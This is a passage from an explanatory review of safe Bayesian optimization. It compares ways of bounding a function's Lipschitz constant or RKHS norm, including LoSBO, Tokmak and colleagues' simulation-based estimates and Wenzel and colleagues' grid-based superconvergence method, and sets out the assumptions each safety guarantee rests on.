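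The guarantee now depends on L. If the real slope can be 4, performance 2 units away could be as low as 1. In the experiments, LoSBO used a value of L calculated from the true function and increased by 10%, so its perfect record does not show how it would perform with an engineer's guess. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials already have to be safe.

Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, simulate many random functions that fit the trials so far and set the limit near the top of the range of their norms. In a test with 200 functions, the limit was too low for only two. They also prove that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability, which the earlier *PACSBO* (2024) had not done. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm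 is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the true function, so their method replaces one assumption about that function with another.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that a finite number of measurements generally gives only a lower bound on the norm, because the function can vary arbitrarily between the measured points. Their method measures the function on finer and finer grids and extrapolates from how the lower bound grows. In their tests on functions with a known norm, the version designed to give an upper bound fell below the true norm only once, by less than 0.01%. The method needs noise-free measurements, safe access to the whole grid, a smoother function than is usually required, and few dimensions. It therefore suits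 a controller that engineers can evaluate on a computer, but not a robot that could break during the measurements. Many papers, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), still assume that the norm is known.

Tokmak and colleagues also point out that the function is likely to be roughest where it is unsafe. In their example, a system's distance from balance is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if that number is 0.9999, and grown by about the same factor if it is 1.0001. Trials with safe settings give little indication of this growth. They therefore estimate separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. These regions often contain no unsafe settings. When a region does include them, safety again depends on the simulated functions being as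 rough there as the real one.
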